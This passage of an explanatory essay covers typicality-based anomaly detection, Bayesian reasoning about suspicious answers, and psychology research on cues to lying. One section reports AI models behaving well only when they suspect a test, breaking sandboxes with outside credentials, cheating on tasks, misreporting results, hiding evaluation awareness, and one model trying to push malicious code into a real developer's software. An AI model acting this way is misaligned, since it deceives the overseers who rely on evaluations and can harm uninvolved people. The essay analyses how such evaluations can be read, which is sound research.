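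Machine-learning researchers turned to typicality because of a failure with *generative models* of images. These models learn to produce new images like those in a training set, and they can also assign a probability density to any image. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like frogs, horses and ships, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Researchers had expected images unlike the training set to get low densities. The model also never produced anything resembling a house number when it generated new images.

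Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are like the run of 100 heads. Imagine a model that starts from a plain grey image and adds independent random variation to each of its 3,072 numbers. Plain grey has the highest density of all, but the model will practically never generate it, because that would require all the variations to be close to zero at once. So they proposed flagging a batch of *M* images if its average surprise is too far from the expected value in either direction. A batch passes if

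| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε.

They estimated H from the average surprise of the training images. To set ε, they drew many random batches of the same kind of images, which the model had not trained on, and chose a value at which 99% of the batches would pass the test.

The test worked well on some collections. When the model was trained on house numbers, the test flagged 98% of pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs and only 1% of pairs of new house numbers. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten house numbers.

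The test failed when foreign images had about the expected surprise. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave letters of the alphabet almost the same spread of densities as clothes, and the test caught about 1% of the letters even in batches of 25. With another model, trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR photographs were closer to the expected surprise than new photographs of faces were, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR photographs without also rejecting the faces.

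*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial outlier that always passes the typicality test. It repeats the same two numbers, chosen so that the average of their squares exactly matches the test's expected value. Similarly, if the man in the herring diary example writes "toast" on exactly every tenth day, his diary has ten toasts and the average amount of surprise, so it gets a perfect score. An examiner would notice the pattern at once, but the formula uses only the total.

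Wang and colleagues also tried a two-sided test, which flags unusually high as well as unusually low densities, on one model trained on CIFAR-10. The test raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69, but lowered the AUC for celebrity faces, which had tended to get low densities anyway, from 0.88 to 0.77. An examiner who starts to distrust very probable answers will therefore get worse at catching deceivers whose answers are improbable.

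Wang and colleagues also criticised the benchmarks. A simple test of how neighbouring pixels vary together did well on the standard collections, so detectors could succeed there using texture alone. When the researchers used foreign images with similar texture but different subjects, the two-sided density test scored only 0.55 to 0.59.

### The same answer in different units

Even with a perfect model of truthful answers, how typical an answer looks can depend on how it is expressed. Suppose that truthful drivers take between one and two hours to cover 60 miles, and that every time in this range is equally likely. In hours, no answer is more typical than any other. If we convert the same times to average speeds, the slower journeys cluster near 30 miles an hour and the faster ones spread out towards 60. The density at 30 is four times the density at 60, so a driver who reports 60 looks unusual.

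Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved a general version of this. For continuous measurements, a reversible change of units can nearly always give each point any chosen density, and so reverse the ranking of usual and unusual answers. The typicality test has the same weakness, because if the new units make the density equal everywhere, every answer has exactly the average surprise and passes. Le Lan and Dinh also showed that, with two or more measurements, one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

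Converting hours to speeds multiplies the density at each point by a factor that depends only on the conversion. The factor is the same for liars and truthful drivers, so it cancels in a likelihood ratio. If liars are twice as likely as truthful drivers to claim a time close to one hour, they are also twice as likely to claim a speed close to 60. Le Lan and Dinh favour ratios for this reason, but point out that using one requires an explicit guess about how the anomalies behave. A lie detector based on a ratio therefore needs a model of how liars answer.

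Wording creates a similar problem, because somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose 60% of people were at home and describe this in ten equally common ways, while 10% were at the pub and all say "at the pub". The most common answer is "at the pub" if the examiner counts exact wordings, but being at home if the examiner counts places. Le Lan and Dinh mention two such choices, the language and the *tokenization*, which is how a language model's software cuts text into pieces. A likelihood ratio only partly avoids this problem, since grouping answers can hide a difference between how liars and truthful people talk. But splitting answers by wording doesn't change the ratio if both groups choose their words in the same way.

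### Research in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Li and colleagues, whose image detector could not tell dogs from cats, extended their criticism to generative models. They argued that the density of an answer under the reference does not by itself show whether the answer came from somewhere else. In their simplest example, familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign numbers follow one around 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and +2 as equally strange and gets an AUC of about 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left, rates higher numbers as stranger and gets 0.92. It does better because the foreign numbers are centred to the right of the familiar ones, which nobody could learn from the familiar numbers alone. They add that typicality can be defined in several ways, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

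Researchers also disagree about why foreign images get high densities. Lily Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the models are inaccurate, and rejected the typical-set explanation. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) had found, on artificial data, that a trained model's typical set often overlaps little with the true one. It proposed training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical under all of them. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, 2024) acknowledge the criticism of the typical-set explanation but still combine typicality with density in a single score.

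The typicality test is still a standard point of comparison. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes it in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports that it scored 0.79 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.42 on faces, which is worse than guessing. The test rated genuine CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most suspicious images because they were simple.

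Bomatter and colleagues' own method runs the generative model backwards to turn an image into what should be random noise, then checks whether the noise looks random. It checks for patterns as well as totals, so it might catch the diary with toast on every tenth day. It scored 0.95 on house numbers and 0.67 on faces. It can keep the false positive rate below a chosen level using only familiar images, but it still wrongly flagged some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

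Foreign examples get unexpectedly high densities much less often when each example has fewer measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested 47 tables of data, most with fewer than 100 columns. Flagging examples with low densities gave an average AUC of 0.86, the best of the 14 methods they compared. They counted a failure only when most other detectors did clearly better, so tables on which nearly every method did badly were not counted. They attribute the difference between tables and images to images having far more measurements, which are also more strongly related.

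This matters for examiners who reduce an answer to a few numbers, such as its length or how many details it contains. When a single measurement follows a bell curve, most truthful answers fall near the most probable value. A witness who describes the burglary in exactly 120 words, the average in the earlier example, is where truthful answers are most concentrated, so the typical-set argument gives no reason to suspect them.

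## Can both extremes be suspicious at once?

Liars' answers may cluster both close to the average answer and far from it. If so, an examiner can reasonably distrust both kinds of answer, provided that they treat the answers in between as evidence of honesty.

### Some answer has to be reassuring

Suppose 100 of 1,000 speakers are deceiving, so the prior probability of deception is 10%. An examiner puts each speaker into one group based on their answers. If deceivers made up more than 10% of every group, there would be more than 100 of them in total. So if deceivers make up more than 10% of one group, they must make up less than 10% of another.

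The general proof takes one line. Write D for deception and *a* for each answer the speaker might give:

P(D) = Σ P(D and a) = Σ P(a) × P(D | a).

The first step holds because the speaker gives exactly one of the answers, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. Since the weights P(a) add up to 1, the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. An average can't be lower than all the numbers being averaged, so the answers can't all raise the probability of deception.

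The list of answers has to include silence, refusal and "I don't remember". An examiner who would find every possible story suspicious can still be coherent if they would have found silence reassuring, but few examiners would.

If the examiner sorts answers only into typical and atypical, at most one of the two can be suspicious. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers are deceptive, and that 60 of those are among the 200 atypical answers. The probability of deception is then 30% for an atypical answer and 5% (40 of 800) for a typical one. Another examiner might have evidence that typical answers are the suspicious ones, but nobody can have good evidence for both views about the same speakers.

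### A detector that flags both ends

Two suspicious extremes therefore require a third band. Suppose that 5% of truthful speakers give answers very close to the reference, 85% fall in the middle and 10% are far away. Deceivers are more spread out, perhaps because some copy a standard story and others improvise badly: 30% are very close, 40% in the middle and 30% far away. With the same 1,000 speakers, the result is:

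| Band | Truthful speakers | Deceivers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close | 45 | 30 | 6 | 40% |
| Middle | 765 | 40 | 0.47 | about 5% |
| Far | 90 | 30 | 3 | 25% |

Both extremes are suspicious here, and the overall rate of deception is still 10%. Deceivers make up 40% of the 7.5% of speakers whose answers are very close to typical, about 5% of the 80.5% in the middle, and 25% of the 12% whose answers are atypical. Given 1,000 answers, an examiner who used only two categories and counted the very close answers as typical would find 70 deceivers among 880 typical answers, or 8%. That rate looks mildly reassuring, although the typical category includes the most suspicious answers.

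A similar rule holds for likelihood ratios, whatever the prior. Averaged over truthful speakers, the ratio can't exceed 1:

Σ P(a | truthful) × [P(a | deceiving) / P(a | truthful)] = Σ P(a | deceiving) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers every answer that truthful speakers sometimes give. In the example it is 0.05 × 6 + 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.10 × 3, which is 1. Truthful speakers as a group gain from answering, because their average probability of deception drops from 10% to 8.7%. But 135 of the 900 land in an outer band and look worse than before, through no fault of their own.

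A middle answer can lower the probability of deception too little to notice. If only 2% of answers fall in the outer bands and half of those are deceptive, a middle answer lowers the probability from 10% to 9.2%. But an examiner who distrusts half of all answers can't justify distrusting them very much. Even if all 100 deceivers in a group of 1,000 speakers were among the 500 distrusted, the probability of deception among those 500 would average only 20%.

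### How double binds arise

The three-band detector is coherent because the examiner sets the reference, the bands and the rates before hearing the answer, and because most truthful speakers can give an answer in the middle band. A double bind can arise if any of these conditions fails.

An examiner may decide which extreme is suspicious after seeing the answer. Detectives thought Jeffrey Deskovic too distraught and Marty Tankleff not distraught enough. These were separate cases, but suppose one detective would have drawn both conclusions. Say that 30% of innocent people show a lot of grief, 40% a moderate amount and 30% very little. If the detective thinks each extreme is twice as common among the guilty, then 60% of guilty people show a lot of grief and another 60% show very little, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%. The detective could consistently think each extreme is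 one and a half times as common among the guilty. But then only 10% of guilty people would show moderate grief, so moderate grief would be fairly good evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Writing down the percentages before the interview would expose the problem.

Choosing the direction after seeing the answer also raises a statistical test's false positive rate. If 5% of truthful answers lie above an upper threshold and 5% below a lower one, an examiner who picks the threshold this way will wrongly flag 10% of truthful answers, not 5%.

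Switching the reference between answers has a similar effect. The man who nearly always eats herring looked odd beside his neighbours if he said "herring", and odd beside his own past if he said "toast". The earlier limit on the likelihood ratio was 1/*q*, where *q* is how often truthful speakers give an answer. For an examiner who knows the man's habits, that limit is 1.1 for "herring" and 100 for "toast". For an examiner who knows only the town's habits, it is 1,000 for "herring" and 3 for "toast". Using either reference for both answers leaves the man one fairly safe answer, but an examiner who judges "herring" by the town and "toast" by the man's past could count either answer heavily against him. An examiner with both kinds of information should combine them into a single estimate of what this man would truthfully say.

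In other cases the middle band exists but is so narrow that few truthful speakers reach it. If a fraction *m* of truthful speakers reach it, an answer outside it has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(1 − *m*). In the burglary example, where truthful accounts average 120 words with a standard deviation of 30, only about 1.3% of truthful witnesses use exactly 120. If an examiner finds only that length reassuring, any other length should raise the probability of deception from 10% to at most 10.1%.

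A band wide enough for most truthful speakers can still be too narrow for some. In the three-band example, an answer in either outer band has a combined likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose witnesses who speak the examiner's language poorly give short accounts, and only 20% of them reach the middle band when truthful. For them, the ratio can't be higher than 1.25, and an examiner who uses 4 will wrongly accuse many of them.

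The last double bind comes from speakers who learn the rule. Suppose that deceivers who know about the three bands always aim for the middle and succeed, while truthful speakers carry on as before. The probability of deception in each band then depends on how many deceivers know:

| Deceivers who know the rule | Very close | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| 60% | 21% | 9% | 12% |
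| 80% | 12% | 10.3% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 11.6% | 0% |

As the middle band becomes more suspicious, the outer bands become less so. A truthful speaker has no way to avoid suspicion only if the examiner starts to distrust middle answers, because clever liars aim for them, but keeps the old figures for the ends. All three bands would then be above 10%. Truthful speakers may change their answers too. One who leaves out an odd but true detail, such as a missing emu, to sound normal gives up something the examiner could have checked.

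### Good behaviour by models that suspect a test

AI developers face a version of this last problem in safety tests. A deceptive model (here, one that would misbehave if it thought nobody was checking) has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it has become common.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported the results of an automated audit that used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures of 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered the possibility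 that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The 96% figure is a looser measure, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

Some tests are easy to recognise. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, to separate test prompts from ordinary use. It classed every prompt from one insider-trading test and 94% of those from a sandbagging test as test-like, but only 37% of a set of shorter, more lifelike prompts about lying. The probe is imperfect, with an AUC of 0.82 on the data the researchers used to select it.

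Meanwhile, measured behaviour has improved. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic acknowledged that the new model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it suspects more often that it is being tested. For example, if a model recognised 96% of tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, an overall failure rate of 3.1% would mean it misbehaved in about 78% of the rest. This is only an illustration, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and nobody has evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

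*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect of awareness directly. The author gave models a task containing an obvious temptation to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

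At these rates, the extra line makes a clean run weaker evidence of honesty without making it evidence of cheating. A model that behaves like Fable 5.2 stays clean in 66% of runs without the line and 93% with it, while an imaginary honest model stays clean in 99% whatever the prompt. The likelihood ratio of a clean run, cheating model to honest model, is therefore 0.66 / 0.99, or 0.67, without the line and 0.93 / 0.99, or 0.94, with it. A ratio below 1 favours honesty. If the two kinds of model are equally likely at first and the runs are independent, ten clean runs lower the probability of the cheating kind from 50% to 2% without the line, but only to 35% with it. A clean run would be evidence of cheating only if the cheating kind stayed clean *more* often than the honest kind, which would raise the ratio above 1.

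Bad behaviour loses less of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. Even with the extra line, a single cheating run is seven times as probable from the cheating kind. It is therefore consistent to treat failures in a recognised test as serious evidence and successes as very weak evidence, as long as successes still count for a little.

UK AISI researchers reached a similar conclusion about failures after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when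 asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved much better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. If the models did recognise a test, the improvement is weak evidence of better values, but it still isn't evidence of worse ones.

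### Could good behaviour count against a model?

Some researchers have reason to go further than discounting. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception and aware of evaluations may try to appear benign during them and act differently once deployed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

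A deceptive model that recognises a test has a motive to be perfect, whereas an honest one makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose that honest models handle 90% of difficult cases well, and deceptive models that recognise the test handle 99% well. One good result is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a deceptive model as from an honest one. But a deceptive model will handle all of 50 independent cases well about 60% of the time, and an honest one about 0.5% of the time. A spotless record is therefore about 117 times as likely from a deceptive model, which is enough to raise the probability of deception from 1% to 54%. Ten unanimous witnesses were less convincing than three for the same reason.

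Spotless records sometimes deserve a second look. Fable 5.2's results on another set of tests struck peralice as "almost unbelievably honest", with hardly any cheating in most of them. When the grading software flagged a few solutions, peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code. The evidence against the model was the false statements found by checking its answers, rather than its unusually clean record.

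If a good result raises suspicion of deception, a bad one must lower it. With the figures above, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so a developer should be relieved to see one. That might be sensible for clumsy mistakes that a careful deceiver would avoid, but hardly for an attack on a stranger's software. The argument therefore requires a specific kind of failure that honest models commit more often than deceptive ones, and measured rates for both, which are missing. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. For another recent model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

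Another danger is that nothing could ever count against the suspicion. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows the model o3 through training. In one test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, the rate of bad actions fell from 95.2% at a late training stage to 0.7% in the deployed version. Reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell these apart.

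Changes in what models say about tests are just as ambiguous. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast reported. A suspicious reader could take the fall as a sign of concealment, and there is some basis for that. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. But a reader who would also have taken a rise as a sign of scheming is deciding which change is suspicious after seeing the result.

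The averaging rule implies that if no possible observation would lower the probability that a model is deceptive, none can raise it. Someone who says that a perfect deceiver would pass every test can't also cite the passes as evidence that a model is one. This leaves the probability at the prior rather than refuting the hypothesis, and the prior may be high enough to justify precautions.

To test a suspicion of deception, researchers need situations in which deceptive and honest models would act differently. One method, from a paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers train one copy to believe that the company's leaders value honesty but the automated grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying, and train the other to believe the reverse. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should be more honest in the first case, and one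 that seeks the grader's reward should be more honest in the second. In a test where finishing the job meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, a late training version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reports these figures in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The opposite result would have counted against reward-seeking, so the model could have escaped this suspicion.

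Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes building tests from real conversations with identifying details removed. If a model can't tell such a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in the test is useful evidence again.

Researchers can also compare tests with real use after release. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this for six models working on long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did better in real use, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that saved its best behaviour for tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether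 the stated purpose was correct. Some of the poor test results may therefore have come from models that noticed the test and misjudged what the examiner wanted.

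## What experiments show about truthful and false human accounts

Most of the figures given so far for how human liars talk were illustrative. To estimate real figures, psychologists ask some volunteers to tell the truth and others to lie, then have raters who don't know who lied count features of the accounts. Liars could plausibly sound either too typical or odd, for different reasons.

Someone who invents a weekend in Barcelona has to build it from general knowledge of such weekends, so it will probably include a famous market, a beach and a dinner. Liars also tend to keep their stories simple, which makes them easier to remember and gives an investigator less to check. Both tendencies make the account close to what anyone would expect. But the liar doesn't know what a visitor would have learned by being there, so an ordinary-sounding account may include an afternoon in a museum that was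 closed that day, or a ten-minute walk between two places an hour apart.

### Complications and common knowledge

Truthful people usually give more details than liars. Practitioners told the psychologist Aldert Vrij and his team that they couldn't use this difference, because nobody can count details during an interview or know how many an honest person should give. The team therefore introduced cues that occur less often and should be easier to notice.

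A *complication* is an event that makes the situation more complex, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. A *common knowledge detail* is stereotypical information about an event, for example that it had an Oscars theme "so everybody was dressed up". A *self-handicapping strategy* is a reason for not giving information, such as saying there isn't much to tell about a bungee jump because it was over so quickly.

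*The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) combined 14 studies of these cues. In most of them, people described a trip or memorable event that they had either experienced or made up. The researchers measured each difference with *Cohen's d*, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Truth tellers' accounts contained more complications (d = 0.51 to 0.62), fewer common knowledge details (d = -0.40 to -0.46) and fewer self-handicapping strategies (d = -0.37 to -0.50). The ranges cover a first telling, the new information in a second telling, and both together.

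These differences are moderate, and the groups overlap a great deal. For complications in a first telling, d was 0.58. If the counts follow bell curves with the same spread, 28% of truth tellers report fewer complications than the average liar, and a randomly chosen truth teller reports more than a randomly chosen liar 66% of the time (an AUC of 0.66). An examiner who flags accounts that fall below the midpoint between the two averages will flag 61% of liars and 39% of truth tellers. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 20% probability of deception to 28%. Even if all three cues were independent, the best combination of them would classify only about 65% of each group correctly.

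The number of common knowledge details also depends on the event. A holiday follows a familiar pattern, so it is easier to describe in stereotypes than a strange event that happened an hour ago. Truthful people use stereotypes too, especially if they don't see why anyone would want more detail. Vrij and his team sometimes deal with this by playing people a *model statement*, a recording of someone describing an unrelated event at length, so they know how much to say.

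The same sentence can suggest both that a speaker is truthful and that they are lying. "We spent a couple of hours at the National Museum" contains a time and a place, which truth tellers mention more often than liars do. But the sentence as a whole is a common knowledge detail, which liars use more often. An examiner who counts only one of these features can reach either verdict, depending on which one they count.

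### Unusual and superfluous details

Unusual details count in a speaker's favour under *Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (CBCA), a list of 19 criteria that psychologists developed to assess children's reports of sexual abuse. Courts in several countries accept it as evidence. *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults* (Amado, Arce and colleagues, 2016) combined 39 studies of adults. True accounts contained more unusual details than false ones (d = 0.31) and slightly more superfluous details, which the story didn't need (d = 0.14). The quantity of details separated true from false accounts better (d = 0.55).

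The effect for unusual details varies widely between studies. After correcting for unreliable coding, Amado and colleagues estimated that the effect in 80% of settings lies between -0.59 and 1.42. In some settings, then, false accounts may contain *more* unusual details than true ones. We should expect this if some liars embellish and others avoid unusual details.

CBCA also has a criterion for complications, but it counts only unexpected ones. Vrij's team would count a planned stop in another town on the way to a holiday as a complication, but CBCA would not. The effect for unexpected complications was 0.25, less than half the effect Vrij's team found with the broader definition.

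The two systems also treat forgetting differently. Under CBCA, a witness who can't remember which restaurants they went to gains credibility, because truthful people admit gaps in their memory more often (d = 0.25). If the witness adds "because we went there three months ago", the remark counts against them as a self-handicapping strategy. Amado and colleagues tested a very similar criterion, giving reasons for a lack of memory, and found a small difference in the opposite direction (d = 0.15), which could easily be chance. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that excuses about memory may be less revealing than excuses about having experienced little, as with the bungee jump.

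Combined scores should do better than single criteria, though estimates of how much better vary. Amado and colleagues found d = 0.55 for the total CBCA score. In *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016) found an effect of 1.03 across 56 studies of CBCA and *Reality Monitoring*, a related method that looks for signs of perception such as sounds and places. The results varied greatly from study to study. Effects were larger when a statistical formula weighted the criteria than when researchers added them up. However, a formula fitted to a few dozen statements will look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the same statements.

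Oberlader and colleagues say that meeting the criteria makes an account more likely to be true, but that failing to meet them doesn't imply fabrication. The event may have been simple, or the witness may not have wanted to say much. If a high score lowers the probability of deception, a low score must raise it, by the law of total probability, but it may raise it very little. With d = 0.55 and a threshold halfway between the average scores for true and false accounts, a low score has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favor of deception. For a witness with little to describe, the ratio would be closer to 1.

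High CBCA scores can also mislead, because a liar can borrow details from real experience. For example, someone who visited Barcelona last year can include the broken lift and rude waiter from that trip in a false account of going again this year. In some of the studies that Oberlader and colleagues reviewed, familiarity with the event affected CBCA scores more than truthfulness did.

An examiner who wants to avoid believing any liars will disbelieve many honest people. In an earlier study of domestic violence cases that Amado and colleagues describe, some fabricated statements met 13 criteria. Accepting only statements that met at least 14 would have identified 36% of the true ones. Treating the rest as lies would mean a false positive rate of 64%.

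### Why true stories can be both messier and more plausible

People tend to rate true accounts as more plausible than false ones, although one might expect the opposite if liars stay close to what everyone knows about an event. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 158 possible cues to deception, Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that truthful stories were slightly more plausible (d = 0.23). Plausibility was the eighth strongest of the 50 cues that researchers had studied more than five times. In *Plausibility*, Vrij, Deeb and colleagues (2021) revisited five of their own experiments, in which raters had judged how likely it was that events happened as described. Truth tellers scored higher in all five, with effects between 0.71 and 1.18.

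The findings don't conflict, because they measure typicality against different references. A common knowledge detail is typical of the general idea of a holiday. A rater who judges plausibility compares the account with real holidays, which usually include small mishaps. Suppose 20 things can go wrong on a trip, each with an independent probability of 10%. A trip on which nothing goes wrong is more probable than any other single combination, but it happens only 12% of the time. In McGrew's terms, broken air conditioning in a hotel is improbable in detail but not by type. Most true accounts will include some mishap of this type, so an account without any is atypical, like the run of 100 heads from the biased coin.

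In all five experiments, accounts with more complications received higher plausibility ratings, which supports this explanation. Vrij and colleagues suggest that raters recognise complications from their own lives, and that an account without them seems "abnormally smooth". Details, complications and checkable sources, such as named witnesses or receipts, together explained about 37% of the variation in the ratings.

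Some of the rest probably depends on what people know about the situation. In one experiment, a businessman travelling from Tokyo to Barcelona pretended that he was going for a weekend break. He described the sights he would visit and complications in planning the trip, and he could show a hotel reservation. But he was staying for less than 48 hours, and hardly anybody flies from Tokyo to Barcelona and back for two days of sightseeing. His story's oddity is evidence of deception because few truthful tourists would give these dates, while a business traveller hiding the purpose of a short trip might well have to give them because they are his real travel dates.

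Background knowledge can make people much more accurate at judging deception. Vrij and colleagues cite experiments in which observers judged, for example, whether someone with a high test score had cheated. Observers who had first learned facts such as how hard the questions were were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for those who hadn't.

It isn't clear why plausibility worked so much better in the five experiments than in DePaulo's review. All five came from the same research group, and the larger effects may depend on that group's interviews and raters. Vrij and colleagues advise against using plausibility to judge individuals for now, partly because people can disagree about what is normal. A rater who has never been poor or crossed a border illegally may find true accounts of those experiences implausible.

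### Repeating a story and reconstructing a memory

Psychologists have proposed that liars should be at least as consistent as truth tellers, although many people take inconsistency as a sign of lying. Under this *repeat versus reconstruct* hypothesis, a liar prepares a story and repeats it as closely as possible, while a truthful person rebuilds the event from memory each time, and so loses some details, recovers others and changes the order. But liars also have to remember what they made up, and those who forget will contradict themselves.

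*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports four meta-analyses, one for each way of comparing statements. They draw on 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The effect size, g, is nearly the same as d, and a positive value means liars were less consistent. The last column converts g into an AUC, again assuming bell curves with equal spread.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | Chance that a random liar is less consistent than a random truth teller |
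|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different people about the same event | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The small effect within a single statement came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. The evidence for it is also weak, since the data were only 1.9 times as probable if liars and truth tellers differ as if they don't. For repeated statements, the data were nearly ten times as probable if the groups don't differ as if they do. This average doesn't support an immigration judge who infers lying from changes between interviews or from a story that sounds memorised.

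Liars were neither more nor less consistent than truth tellers across repeated statements, which partly fits the repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis. Some liars may repeat a story too well while others forget theirs, so the two effects cancel out. The kind of interview may also matter. The thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* reports an experiment with 150 people in which interviewers changed the question format between two interviews. Liars then repeated less of their earlier accounts than truth tellers did, presumably because a prepared story is easier to repeat when the interviewer asks for it in the same way.

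The effect sizes d and g measure only the gap between averages, so they can't show whether liars are sometimes suspiciously consistent. Suppose liars were as consistent as truth tellers on average, but the standard deviation of their scores was one and a half times as large. The effect size would be zero, yet 18% of liars and under 5% of truth tellers would be more than two of the truth tellers' standard deviations from the average. Extreme consistency and extreme inconsistency would then both be evidence of lying. To test for this pattern, researchers would have to report the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

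For groups, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether liars agree with one another less often than truth-tellers, more often or equally often. Liars who have planned a story together may agree very closely, while truthful companions may give different accounts because they noticed different things.

Only the comparison with outside evidence separated liars from truth tellers strongly. With an effect size of 1.38, about 8% of truth tellers would give accounts that fit the evidence less well than the average liar's. The difference was largest when interviewers revealed the evidence late or bit by bit. For example, police might have camera footage of a suspected shoplifter in the shop and ask about the suspect's day without mentioning the footage. A thief may leave out the visit to the shop, which an innocent shopper has little reason to do. If the police mention the footage first, the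 thief can admit visiting the shop but deny stealing anything.

This method compares a suspect's account with the facts of the case, so a liar can't match them just by telling a typical story. However, an innocent shopper may forget a brief visit. The method also needs evidence that the suspect doesn't know about, which researchers could arrange in the experiments.

### When everything the liar says is true

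A liar can avoid most contradictions by leaving things out. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026) sent 145 people to follow a man through a city. He took money from a cash machine, received a package from someone in a shopping centre and handed it to someone else in a park. One group of participants then reported everything. The researchers told a second group to hide the meeting in the park, and a third to hide both meetings and the visit to the shopping centre. The liars could tell the truth about everything else.

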